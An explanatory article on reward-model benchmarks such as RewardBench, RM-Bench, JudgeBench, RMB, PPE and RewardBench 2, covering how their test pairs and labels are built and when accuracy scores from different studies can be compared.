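# Reward-model benchmarks: how they are run and when their scores can be compared

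## What a reward-model benchmark measures

A reward model is a machine-learning model that rates how good a response to a prompt is, usually with a single number. Developers of large language models use it in place of human raters, who cannot read every response the language model produces during training. A reward-model benchmark uses a fixed set of prompts and responses with known labels to test whether the reward model ranks the better response above the worse one.

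Reward models have two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model in training writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model towards responses with higher scores. In best-of-N selection, an unchanged language model writes N responses to one prompt, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. A mistake by the reward model results in one bad answer in best-of-N selection, but in RLHF it can train the language model to write more answers of the same kind.

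### Training pairs, test pairs and accuracy

Developers train a reward model on one set of preference pairs and test it on another. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labeled better (the chosen response) and the other worse (the rejected response). The label can come from a person, another language model, or a check such as a unit test.

Most reward models learn through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, give the standard version. If *r* is the score for a response, the probability that the chosen response *c* beats the rejected response *r′* is

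$$P(c \succ r') = \frac{e^{r(c)}}{e^{r(c)} + e^{r(r')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(c) - r(r'))}}$$

The Bradley-Terry model computes the probability that one response is preferred to another from the difference between their reward scores, so adding ten to both scores does not change the probability. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the preferred response, and training lowers the average loss over all training pairs. Two equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of about 0.69.

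Benchmarks mostly report something cruder. Accuracy is the share of test items on which the chosen response gets the highest score:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\text{items where } r(c) > r(r') \text{ for every rejected response}}{\text{all items}}$$

An example from Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, shows how the measures differ. They gave a reward model named URM-LLaMa-3-8B three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" is wrong, and it scored 4.47. A longer answer with the same error and an extra clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics scored 4.66. Setting the correct answer against each wrong one gives two test pairs:

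| Rejected response | Score difference | Verdict | Probability of the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short wrong answer | +0.01 | success | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Long wrong answer | −0.18 | failure | 0.46 | 0.79 |

Accuracy is 50%. The success counts in full, even though a margin of 0.01 is close to a coin toss. But accuracy doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, which varies between reward models. Multiplying all three scores by ten doesn't change which answers score higher, but it raises the average loss from 0.74 to 1.30. Accuracy is therefore easier to compare across models, though it ignores the size of the margins.

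Accuracy also depends on the test's format. If the three answers form a single best-of-three item, the correct one must score higher than both of the others. It scores lower than the long wrong answer, so accuracy falls to zero even though the three scores are the same.

### Kinds of reward model

URM-LLaMa-3-8B returns a number directly, but other reward models need some translation before a benchmark can score them.

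- A scalar classifier is a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number.
- A multi-objective model outputs several numbers for different qualities of a response. ArmoRM, for instance, predicts 19 of them, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026).
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the result can still act as one: its score is the logarithm of the probability it gives a response, minus the same quantity for the reference model, usually the model it started from.
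- A generative judge is a language model that gives its verdict in text, often after writing out a critique.

The type of reward model people use depends largely on speed. In *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, Wang (2025) considers only models that output scores directly to be fast enough for common use in reinforcement learning, but generative judges appear on the same leaderboards.

### From validation sets to RewardBench 2

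Before 2024, developers mostly checked a reward model on held-out parts of the datasets used for training, such as Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, OpenAI's Learning to Summarize and Stanford Human Preferences. Lambert and colleagues put the highest achievable score on these sets at 60 to 70%, because the annotators disagreed. Wang points out that the surest way to score well was to overfit the matching training set.

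RewardBench was the first broad alternative. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US research institute, launched it on March 20, 2024 with a post, *RewardBench* (2024), and a leaderboard, code and data. The benchmark has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, in four sections called Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. A fifth section, Prior Sets, keeps some of the older validation data. Lambert and colleagues published the paper in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025.

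According to Wang, the best score rose from 86% at launch to over 95% in December 2024, and he suspects that only about 95% of the labels are right. This is an estimate, not a count of errors, but if it is close, a model that climbs from 95% to 97% may be learning the benchmark's mistakes. In the math pairs, the chosen and rejected responses format their final answers differently, so a model can score points by recognising the format without judging the content. Many labels in Chat Hard come from GPT-4, which helps models trained on GPT-4's preferences. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) also criticises the GPT-4 labels and calls the benchmark close to saturation, but uses it because it remains popular.

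Four harder benchmarks appeared in October 2024. For RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues had the same language model write the right and wrong answers in most domains, then varied their style. The best reward model averaged 70.1%. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) pairs correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions, and Wang gives 64% as the best result for a conventional reward model. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 49 everyday scenarios with labels from GPT-4, and the top model, GPT-4o, scored 73.8%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which combines votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, with answers that a program can grade. The best model scored 69% on the program-graded part.

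Frick and colleagues used several reward models to train language models, then compared human votes for the language models on Chatbot Arena with the reward models' benchmark scores. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce language models that did worse in the votes. Liu and colleagues ran a smaller comparison of benchmark scores with the performance of the trained language models. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench. They used only four reward models, and neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07 and p = 0.51, respectively), so this is only weak evidence for preferring RM-Bench.

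Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues released *RewardBench 2* in June 2025 and published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. It contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users, and most prompts have one chosen and three rejected responses. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from the format alone, because a reward model that wins 95% of separate comparisons would beat all three rejected responses only 86% of the time if the comparisons were independent. Wang attributes a good part of the rest to the Precise Instruction Following subset, which has demands such as answering without the letter "u".

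Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 score and performance in best-of-N selection. The score was much less informative about results with PPO. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, and some of the highest scorers did badly because they started from a different checkpoint than the language model being trained. For instance, reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve a Tulu model, although both descend from the same Llama base model. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF.

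Top scores on RM-Bench are now close to the maximum, as happened with its predecessor. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists a model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series at 96.0%. Both older benchmarks are still in use, for example in *RightDiff* (2026).

### What an official protocol fixes

The official protocol is the procedure a benchmark's authors prescribe. It has six parts: items, labels, input format, verdict rule, averaging and version. Changing any of them can change a reward model's score, even if the model stays the same.

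The items are the easiest part of a benchmark to change. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, which has several correct answers per question and did not suit the study's set-up. It also reserves 500 prompts for developing its method, which leaves 1,263 of the 1,865 prompts for the test. Leaving out Ties affects some models more than others. In the table by Malik and colleagues, the judge LMUnit-llama3.1-70b leads Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B by 5.0 points with Ties and by 1.4 without it.

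Accuracy measures how often a reward model agrees with the benchmark's labels, even when the labels are wrong. When Zhou and colleagues had people check a sample of pairs, their judgments matched GPT-4's labels for 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs. Using human labels instead would therefore reverse about one in four of those labels.

A generative judge's input format includes its instructions. Frick and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 the same graded pairs with two judging prompts, and its accuracy was 68% with one and 59% with the other.

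The verdict rule turns the model's output into a success or a failure. GPT-4o picks the more helpful response in 81.5% of RMB's pairs, but it succeeds on only 63.9% of the lists, where it must prefer the winner to every other response. Tan and colleagues show each pair to a generative judge twice, with the order swapped, and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. A study that showed each pair only once would count some of those judgments as correct.

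The way section scores are averaged can change a model's overall score even when all its judgments stay the same. Lambert and colleagues report 89.0 for ArmoRM on RewardBench, with Prior Sets at half weight. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists the same model at 90.8, with identical scores in the four main sections. The plain mean of those four scores is 90.8, so leaving out Prior Sets explains the whole difference of 1.8 points. That difference is larger than the 0.5-point gain over the strongest baseline that the same table shows for the paper's new method.

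A benchmark's version includes both its data and the date of the result. JudgeBench began with 350 pairs written by GPT-4o, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) counts another 270 written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tan and colleagues warn that pairs can be especially hard for the model that wrote them, so a judge's score may depend on which set a study used. Leaderboard scores also change. In June 2025, Wang was puzzled that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.4 on RewardBench 2's Math subset, far below the smaller Flash at 81.1. The table by Malik and colleagues lists Pro at 89.8 and Flash at 85.2. It uses the better of two prompting strategies for each generative judge, which may explain the increase.

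Sometimes the cause of a difference between reported scores is harder to guess. InternLM2-20B-Reward averages 68.3 on RM-Bench in the original paper and 72.1 in the table that *Patterning in Practice* reproduces. On the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, the two figures are 50.7 and 62.8.

Benchmark sizes need checking against the original papers. *RightDiff* and *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) both swap the sizes of two RewardBench sections; the correct sizes are 740 for Safety and 1,431 for Reasoning. The swap doesn't affect separate section scores, but it would distort an average weighted by size. *Reason Only When Needed* also lists 25,845 instances in RMB, while the original paper reports over 18,000 pairs. The RM-Bench paper gives the chat section 183 prompts in the text but 129 in its table of statistics. Later studies use 129, as does the total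 below. The guessing rates for JudgeBench's generative judges and for the lists in RMB and PPE follow from the test formats.

| Benchmark | Released | Size | Format | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | March 2024 | 2,985 prompts, plus about 17,200 older pairs in Prior Sets | One chosen, one rejected response | 50% |
| RM-Bench | October 2024 | 1,327 prompts, 11,943 comparisons | Three versions of the chosen response against three of the rejected | 50% |
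| JudgeBench | October 2024 | 350 pairs, later 620 | One correct, one incorrect response; generative judges see both orders | 50% for scores; 25% for a judge that guesses afresh in each order |
| RMB | October 2024 | Over 18,000 pairs, plus best-of-N lists | Pairs, and lists with one winner and at least two losers | 50% for pairs; at most 33% for lists |
| PPE | October 2024 | 16,038 pairs with human votes; 2,555 prompts with 32 graded responses each | Pairs, and best-of-N with up to 32 responses | 50% for pairs; the share of correct responses for best-of-N |
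| RewardBench 2 | June 2025 | 1,865 prompts | One chosen, three rejected responses, except in Ties | 25%, except in Ties |

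## Test pairs with a right answer: objective and adversarial splits

In the Schrödinger's cat example, whether the cat illustrates superposition doesn't depend on whether a reader likes the response. Researchers create pairs with a right answer in two ways. They can collect many answers to a question with a known solution and pair a right one with a wrong one, or they can deliberately produce a bad response that looks good.

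*WorldPM* (2025), a study by the Qwen Team and Fudan University, sorts its test sets into objective, adversarial and subjective splits. In an objective split, the label comes from a checkable answer, such as a unit test or a known solution. In an adversarial split, the rejected response looks good but is wrong, off-topic or incomplete. A subjective split records what people or an AI judge preferred. Scores on the three splits change differently as reward models grow, so how to read a result depends on which split it comes from.

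The test sets in this section date from 2023 to 2025, but researchers still use them. *Diffusion Reward Models*, from September 2026, describes PPE, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 in its list of benchmarks.

### Sampling answers and checking them

Frick and colleagues built the correctness part of PPE from five existing tests for language models: MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), MATH (math problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short programming tasks) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check). Their procedure for each test has five steps:

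1. Pick 500 prompts at random, or use all of them if the test has fewer.
2. Have a language model answer each prompt 32 times. Repeat this with four models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and small versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.
3. Grade every response with the test's own checker, for example unit tests for code.
4. Discard prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses are right, with exceptions for tests that have very few answer options.
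5. Keep 128 prompts per model at random, or 512 per test, with adjustments where a test is too small.

This produced the 2,555 prompts with 32 graded responses each. To measure pairwise accuracy, Frick and colleagues draw five pairs of one right and one wrong response for each prompt, which makes 12,775 pairs.

The labels rest on the assumption that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. Tan and colleagues make this assumption more precise by ranking instruction following first, correctness second and style third. For a question about the capital of Spain, the wrong answer "Barcelona" still ranks above "1+1=2", which is true but irrelevant. Style counts only when two responses are equal on the other criteria.

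The discarding in step 4 is meant to remove easy prompts and multiple-choice questions that a model got right by luck, with reasoning that makes no sense. It can't remove all the lucky ones. On a question with ten options, a model that guesses has about a 40% chance of picking the right option at least four times in 32 attempts, which is enough to keep the prompt. The chosen response is then no better reasoned than the rejected one, so a reward model that judges the reasoning has no basis for preferring it.

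Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from difficult questions and the answers of a single strong model, GPT-4o. The questions came from MMLU-Pro for knowledge, LiveBench for reasoning and math, and LiveCodeBench for coding. GPT-4o answered each question several times. Tan and colleagues dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong, and for the rest they paired a right answer with a wrong one. After further filtering, 154 pairs remained in knowledge, 98 in reasoning, 56 in math and 42 in coding.

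Tan and colleagues expected a model that can't answer a question reliably to struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Their overall results fit this. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 64.6% and 64.3%. The two rates differ much more within categories. In coding, GPT-4o solved 73.8% of the problems but judged only 59.5% of the pairs correctly. In math, it solved 58.9% and judged 75.0% correctly. A generative judge's score on an objective split therefore partly measures whether it could do the task itself, although a model can be much better at solving coding problems than at judging solutions to them.

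Liu and colleagues used the same method for the math and code pairs in RM-Bench. They took 447 problems from MATH and 984 programming tasks from HumanEvalPack, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times at temperature 1.0, which makes the answers vary. They then used known solutions and unit tests to sort the answers into right and wrong. They report 529 math pairs and 228 code pairs, but the math figure doesn't fit the paper's description of one pair per prompt, since there were only 447 math prompts.

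The two answers in a code pair can differ very little. In one pair, the task is to write a Python function, `closest_integer`, that rounds a number to the nearest integer and rounds halves away from zero.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Treats halves separately, adding 0.5 to positive numbers and subtracting it from negative ones before cutting off the decimals | Calls Python's built-in `round` |
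| Result for 14.5 | 15 | 14 |
| Result for 15.5 | 16 | 16 |
| Result for 14.6 | 15 | 15 |

Python's `round` takes a number halfway between two integers to the even one, so the rejected function fails on 14.5 and 16.5 but works on 15.5 and on every number that isn't halfway. It would pass unit tests that left out numbers like 14.5. The longer versions of the rejected response also include a false but reassuring claim that `round` does what the task requires.

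### When there is no answer key

The math questions in RewardBench 2 come from real users, so they have no official solutions. Malik and colleagues had eight language models answer each question five times and took the most common answer as the reference. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, compared the responses with this reference, and each test item combined one right response with three wrong ones. Because the most common answer can be wrong and the grading model made mistakes, the researchers checked all 183 items by hand.

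One item is about a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The chosen response correctly calls it acute and scalene. All three rejected responses call it obtuse, and some claim that 80° is more than 90°.

Each prompt in the Precise Instruction Following domain is a user's question with an added constraint, and a program checks whether each response meets the constraint. For example, one user asked for the root meaning of "politics", and the added constraint requires an emoji at the end of every sentence. The chosen response meets it, while the rejected ones explain the word's Greek origin just as well but leave out some of the emojis.

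These 160 items are hard for reward models. The best score in the table of top models is 66.3%, by Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 77.6% in Math and 98.4% in Focus. Malik and colleagues removed the strictest constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because meeting them made the responses noticeably worse. With such a constraint, it would be unclear whether the response that met it should be preferred.

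### What a faulty checker does to the labels

While building JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues found that the program checking answers sometimes rejected a correct one because of its format. A pair with such a response has a wrong label, and a judge can get credit for picking the response with the usual format without reading the solution. They had GPT-4o-mini grade every response again, ignoring the format, and removed those where it disagreed with the checker. They reviewed the disagreements by hand and confirmed that format errors had caused them.

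Reward models can use a similar shortcut on RewardBench's math pairs, even where the labels are right, because of the formatting difference that Wang pointed out. Tan and colleagues report that the strongest model reaches 97% on RewardBench's math and code sets, while the best reward model on JudgeBench gets 64%. They attribute the 97% to contamination, because developers often train reward models on PRM800K, a dataset related to the math pairs. The formatting difference could also raise scores, and the scores alone don't show how much each cause contributes. Putting all the final answers in the same format and rerunning the test would help separate the two.

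Even with sound labels, objective test sets aren't interchangeable. Four reward models appear in the results for both JudgeBench and PPE correctness:

| Reward model | JudgeBench (%) | PPE correctness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 64.3 | 56 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63.4 | 63 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.3 | 61 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 59.4 | 60 |

Three of the models keep their order and have nearly the same score on both sets, but Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B goes from first to last. The mix of subjects can't fully explain its fall, because it also drops from 60% to 54% on the questions from MMLU-Pro, which both benchmarks use. The benchmarks use different language models to write the responses, which may matter, but neither paper tests this. JudgeBench is also small. It has only 42 coding pairs, so one more correct verdict would add 2.4 points to a model's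 coding score. Four of the five reward models that Tan and colleagues tested scored exactly 50% in coding, or 21 pairs.

### Making a wrong answer look right

Many questions have no unit test or known solution, and sampled answers may not contain the mistake that researchers want to study. Adversarial pairs avoid both problems because the researchers choose the flaw in the rejected response.

An early example is LLMBar, from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) by Zeng and colleagues. In each pair, one response follows the instruction better, so the label doesn't depend on taste. One way to make an adversarial pair is to have a language model change the instruction slightly and respond to the changed version. That response becomes the rejected response to the original instruction. Tan and colleagues ran five generative judges on LLMBar's adversarial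 pairs and found a 33-point gap between the best and the worst, close to the 31-point gap on JudgeBench.

RewardBench includes adversarial pairs from LLMBar in its Chat Hard section, and Malik and colleagues used the same method for the 495 items in RewardBench 2's Focus domain. In one of them, the user wants to know the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945:

| | What the response covers |
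|---|---|
| Chosen | Arguments on both sides of the decision |
| Rejected | Effects on international relations after the war |
| Rejected | Long-term environmental effects |
| Rejected | Changes in US public opinion |

Each rejected response could be a good answer to another question, so a reward model that scores mostly on writing quality has little basis for ranking the chosen response higher. Malik and colleagues checked that the method works but didn't check every item, so some rejected responses may still answer the original question.

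Adversarial splits aren't necessarily hard. Of the 21 top models that Malik and colleagues list, 17 score above 90% in Focus. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest Focus score, 80.5%, although it has the highest Math score of the 21.

Liu and colleagues made the chat pairs in RM-Bench by inserting factual errors into correct responses. They started with prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat, and removed 286 that didn't involve factual knowledge, which left 519. GPT-4o wrote a correct response to each prompt, then followed instructions and 23 worked examples to add errors to it. One example moves Changchun from Jilin Province to Yunnan, and another adds a "middle cruciate ligament" to the human knee. Human annotators checked that the original response was right and that the new one contained an error. Only about a quarter or a third of the 519 prompts are in the final benchmark, depending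 on which of the paper's two counts is correct.

*OffsetBias* (Park et al., 2024) provides preference pairs meant to reduce the biases of models that evaluate text. The pairs can be used for both training and testing. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B was trained on them, so a high score on OffsetBias would be poor evidence that it generalizes. RM-Bench is a fairer test for it. On math comparisons where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, it gets 48.3% right, slightly worse than guessing, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B gets 28.4%. The two models differ in more than their use of OffsetBias, so the data may not account for the whole gap.

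#### Are artificial mistakes too easy?

Frick and colleagues object to rejected responses made by altering a good response or changing the prompt. They argue that these forced errors look different from the errors language models make on their own, which are the ones a reward model has to handle in RLHF. A reward model could learn to spot signs of artificial errors and still miss natural ones.

Malik and colleagues tested something close to this while building RewardBench 2's Factuality domain. Some of the wrong responses were ordinary answers that happened to contain mistakes. Others came from models with instructions to make subtle factual errors. Items in which all the rejected responses were ordinary answers were the hardest for reward models, which suggests that the models are good at noticing errors made on instruction. But using only ordinary answers would have left too few items,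 so the final set has both: 213 with natural errors and 269 with instructed ones, according to the paper's appendix. (These add up to 482, while the paper's overview lists 475 items.)

The results from RM-Bench support the same conclusion. When both responses have the same style, the five reward models with the highest averages all score 5 to 16 points higher on the inserted errors in chat than on the sampled errors in math. This is weaker evidence than the Factuality test because the subject changes along with the type of error, and math may be harder.

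The objection is a good reason not to treat an adversarial score as an estimate of how a reward model will do in training, but the pairs are still useful. A reward model that prefers a response about the environmental effects of the atomic bomb has a specific fault that a developer can try to fix. Random samples of ordinary answers might contain very few errors of that kind.

#### Labels from another AI model

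Wang criticised the use of GPT-4 labels in Chat Hard. If GPT-4 gets a pair wrong, a reward model that makes the same mistake gains a point, while one that judges the pair correctly loses it. A larger test set wouldn't remove this problem.

The Factuality domain also gets its labels from AI models, but it has more safeguards. GPT-4o labeled each response accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each group of four. Malik and colleagues discarded the items on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total. They also checked some examples by hand. Requiring agreement removes errors that only one model makes, but not false claims that both models label as accurate.

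### Why the same model should write both responses

Tan and colleagues chose not to pair right answers from one language model with wrong answers from another, partly because a weaker model's mistakes may be easy to spot. Models have distinct styles, so a judge might go by style instead of content. Generative judges also often favor responses from their own model.

Liu and colleagues criticise RewardBench on similar grounds. Its chosen responses typically come from a strong model and its rejected ones from a weak model. In the extreme case, where one model wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one, a reward model could score 100% by recognising which model wrote each response.

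Reward models tend to favor responses from the language model they were built on. Malik and colleagues had reward models score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, then converted the scores to ranks because reward models use different scales. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's responses higher than other reward models did, and the same pattern held for Tulu and Qwen. The effect is small but statistically significant, and it remains when comparing reward models trained on the same data. If Llama wrote the chosen responses and Qwen the rejected ones, reward models built on Llama would have a small advantage unrelated to how well they judge quality.

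In Precise Instruction Following, using one model for all four responses also makes the labels more reliable. Suppose a strong model gives an excellent answer but leaves out the required emojis, and a weak model includes them but gets the facts wrong. It isn't obvious which response should win. When the same model writes all four, their quality is about equal, so the correct response can be chosen by whether it meets the constraint.

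The drawback is that the test disadvantages the model that wrote the responses. Tan and colleagues measured this with their second set of pairs, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude judged 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly but only 44.8% of its own. GPT-4o also scored slightly lower on Claude's pairs (53.9%) than on its own (56.6%), so part of Claude's drop seems to come from its pairs being harder in general. Still, each model scored lower than the other on the pairs it had written. Anyone comparing generative judges should therefore check whether one of them wrote the test responses.

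RM-Bench doesn't always use the same model to write both responses in a pair. Liu and colleagues say in the introduction that GPT-4o wrote both the chosen and the rejected responses. But for 284 of the 441 safety prompts, GPT-4o wrote only the refusals, and an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the harmful answers because they needed a model that would answer harmful requests. Safety scores are by far the highest in RM-Bench. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, for example, averages 95.7% on safety and between 54% and 70% in the other domains. Safety would probably be the easiest domain anyway, because a refusal is easy to tell from instructions for robbing a bank, but using two different models may have made it easier still.

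There is some evidence that mixing responses from different models can be harmless. For the Factuality domain, Malik and colleagues compared items whose four responses all came from one model with items that drew on several. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. In the mixed version, they picked accurate and inaccurate responses at random from the same group of models, so knowing which model wrote a response revealed little about its label, which seems to be the important condition. Using one model guarantees this, while random selection from a common pool only makes it likely, since stronger models will tend to supply more of the accurate responses.

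### Changing the words but not the meaning

Another way to look for shortcuts is to alter existing test pairs. In *reWordBench* (2025), Wu and colleagues rewrite inputs from RewardBench without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding typos. The better response stays the same, so a reward model that scores content should pick the same response before and after the rewrite. Malik and colleagues cite the study as evidence that reward models are surprisingly brittle.

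Rewriting the test pairs is useful when a benchmark has known artefacts. If a reward model scores highly on RewardBench's math pairs because of their formatting, its accuracy should fall once a paraphrase removes the difference in format. Accuracy should fall much less for a model that relies on the mathematics.

The change in accuracy can understate how many verdicts rewriting affects, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that rewriting turns 10% of the verdicts from right to wrong and another 8% from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only two points, although 18% of the verdicts have changed. A study that uses rewritten inputs should therefore report how many verdicts change, as well as the accuracy before and after rewriting.

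A small change to an objective pair can make its label wrong. A typo may stop a program from running, and a paraphrase may add the letter "u" to a response that had to avoid it. Researchers therefore have to rerun the original checker after every change.

### Sets that don't fit the categories

Splitting test pairs into objective and adversarial sets mixes two criteria, how the rejected response was produced and what determines the label. One doesn't always predict the other, as the table shows.

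| Test set | Items | Source of the rejected response | What decides the label | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE correctness | 2,555 prompts | Sampled answers | The original test's checker | Objective |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | Sampled answers | A checker and GPT-4o-mini | Objective |
| RM-Bench math and code | 757 prompts | Sampled answers | Known solutions and unit tests | Objective |
| RewardBench 2 Math | 183 | Sampled answers | Majority vote, then a check by hand | Objective |
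| RewardBench 2 Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Sampled answers that miss a constraint | A program | Objective, with adversarial features |
| RewardBench 2 Factuality | 475 | Natural and instructed errors | Agreement between two AI models | Parts of all three |
| RM-Bench chat | 129 | Inserted errors | Human fact-checking | Adversarial, with a checkable answer |
| RewardBench 2 Focus | 495 | Answers to altered prompts | The method of construction | Adversarial |
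| RewardBench 2 Safety | 450 | Answers to requests the model should refuse | Written rules, GPT-4o and a check by hand | None |
| RM-Bench safety | 441 | Harmful answers or needless refusals | Which list the prompt comes from | None |

Precise Instruction Following is objective because a program can check the constraint. Its pairs also fit the definition of adversarial, because the rejected responses are fluent and on-topic but incomplete. RM-Bench belongs in both categories because its math errors are natural and its chat errors are inserted. An average over all its domains therefore mixes objective and adversarial results.

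Factuality is the hardest domain to classify as objective, adversarial or subjective. It looks objective because whether a claim is true doesn't depend on taste. But more than half of its items contain errors that a model was instructed to make, which is an adversarial method, and the labels come from AI judges, as they do in many subjective sets. A study that puts Factuality in one of these categories should explain why.

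Safety pairs differ because their labels depend on a policy. One item in RewardBench 2 is a request for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The chosen response refuses and warns of infections, and the rejected ones give instructions. No unit test can show that refusing is right, and many people would accept a guide with warnings. Malik and colleagues tried to avoid the most disputed cases by dropping some categories from their initial rules, including subjective matters and requests that treat the model as human, and they checked every remaining item by hand. This makes the labels more consistent, but they still reflect a view about what a language model should do.

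The balance between prompts to refuse and prompts to answer also affects safety scores. RM-Bench has 284 prompts where refusing is right and 157 harmless ones where it is wrong, such as a question about bombing an enemy base in the video game Battlefield 3. A reward model that always preferred refusals would get 64% of these prompts right, or 50% if the two groups counted equally. According to Malik and colleagues, every safety item in RewardBench 2 has one response that doesn't comply and three that do. The same model could score close to 100% there, although some of the correct responses are only partial refusals.

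A reward model can get a high safety score by judging well or by favoring refusals in general. Either way, the score is weak evidence of how well the model judges math or factual accuracy. WorldPM reports safety separately from the three categories, so safety scores don't affect the other averages.

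## Test pairs labelled by preference: subjective splits

Some prompts have neither a correct answer nor a rule for choosing between two responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for an engaging story, which readers may judge by its creativity, pace or plot. The labels in a subjective split usually come from users' votes, trained annotators, or an AI judge, with people checking some of the AI judge's labels.

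### Votes by users

The human-preference part of PPE comes from Chatbot Arena, whose users vote for one of two responses or declare a tie. Frick and colleagues drew 50,000 of these comparisons between 20 popular models, weighting the sample so that each model appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations, then took 16,038 of the remaining pairs. The votes come from 6,120 people, and 55% of the prompts are in English.

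Voters have no guidelines and nobody checks their reasons, which Frick and colleagues consider an advantage. They avoided AI judges and expert annotators because both could introduce biases, and they expect a large number of voters to even out individual quirks. They can also collect new votes at any time, which helps if the old ones leak into training data.

Accuracy on this set excludes ties. An ensemble of AI judges has the highest accuracy, 68.6%, and the best scalar model, Athene-RM-70B, reaches 66.6%. But when Frick and colleagues ranked the 20 language models by the ensemble's verdicts, the ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the users' own. A judge can disagree with almost a third of the votes and still identify the better language models, because errors on single pairs partly cancel out.

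### Trained annotators

HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, both from the chipmaker Nvidia, contain 9,125 and 40,476 pairs respectively. Developers mostly use them for training, so anyone using one as a test set has to check that the reward model wasn't trained on it.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people rate each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. They explain their choice in a sentence or two. They may search the internet but can't use a language model. Annotators of science questions need a relevant degree, and annotators of code need experience as software engineers.

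Wang, Zeng and colleagues then discard any pair for which an annotator found both responses invalid. For each remaining pair, they keep the three scores closest to one another, and discard the pair if those three differ by more than 2. The label is the rounded mean of the three scores. If five annotators give −2, 1, 2, 2 and 2, the label is 2, which doesn't show that one annotator preferred the other response.

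The published agreement between annotators, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, is 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference and 0.878 for its predecessor. Kappa is 0 when annotators agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues attribute the high values partly to the filtering. The figures therefore describe the filtered data, and two annotators seeing a pair for the first time would probably agree less.

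Guidelines make labels more consistent partly by defining what counts as good. The code annotators were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their labels scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding pairs, where only correctness matters.

### AI judges with human checks

To label RMB, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 read each prompt and list five key features of a good response. GPT-4 then scored each response on a five-point scale for how well it matched those features. Two responses to the same prompt became a test pair if their scores differed by less than 2.5 points but were not equal. Leaving out pairs with larger gaps makes the test harder, but also removes the labels that people would be least likely to dispute.

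Like the GPT-4 labels in RewardBench's Chat Hard section, RMB's labels may favor reward models trained on data from GPT-4. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that GPT-4 also tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to respond like it. They don't discuss RMB's labels, but the same reasoning applies to them.

The main defence of RMB's helpfulness labels is the human check, in which three annotators agreed with 75.4% of them. The same annotators also judged pairs from RewardBench and agreed with 74.8% of its helpfulness labels. By this measure RMB's labels are about as good as RewardBench's, although with a sample of 200 pairs the figures could easily be off by several points.

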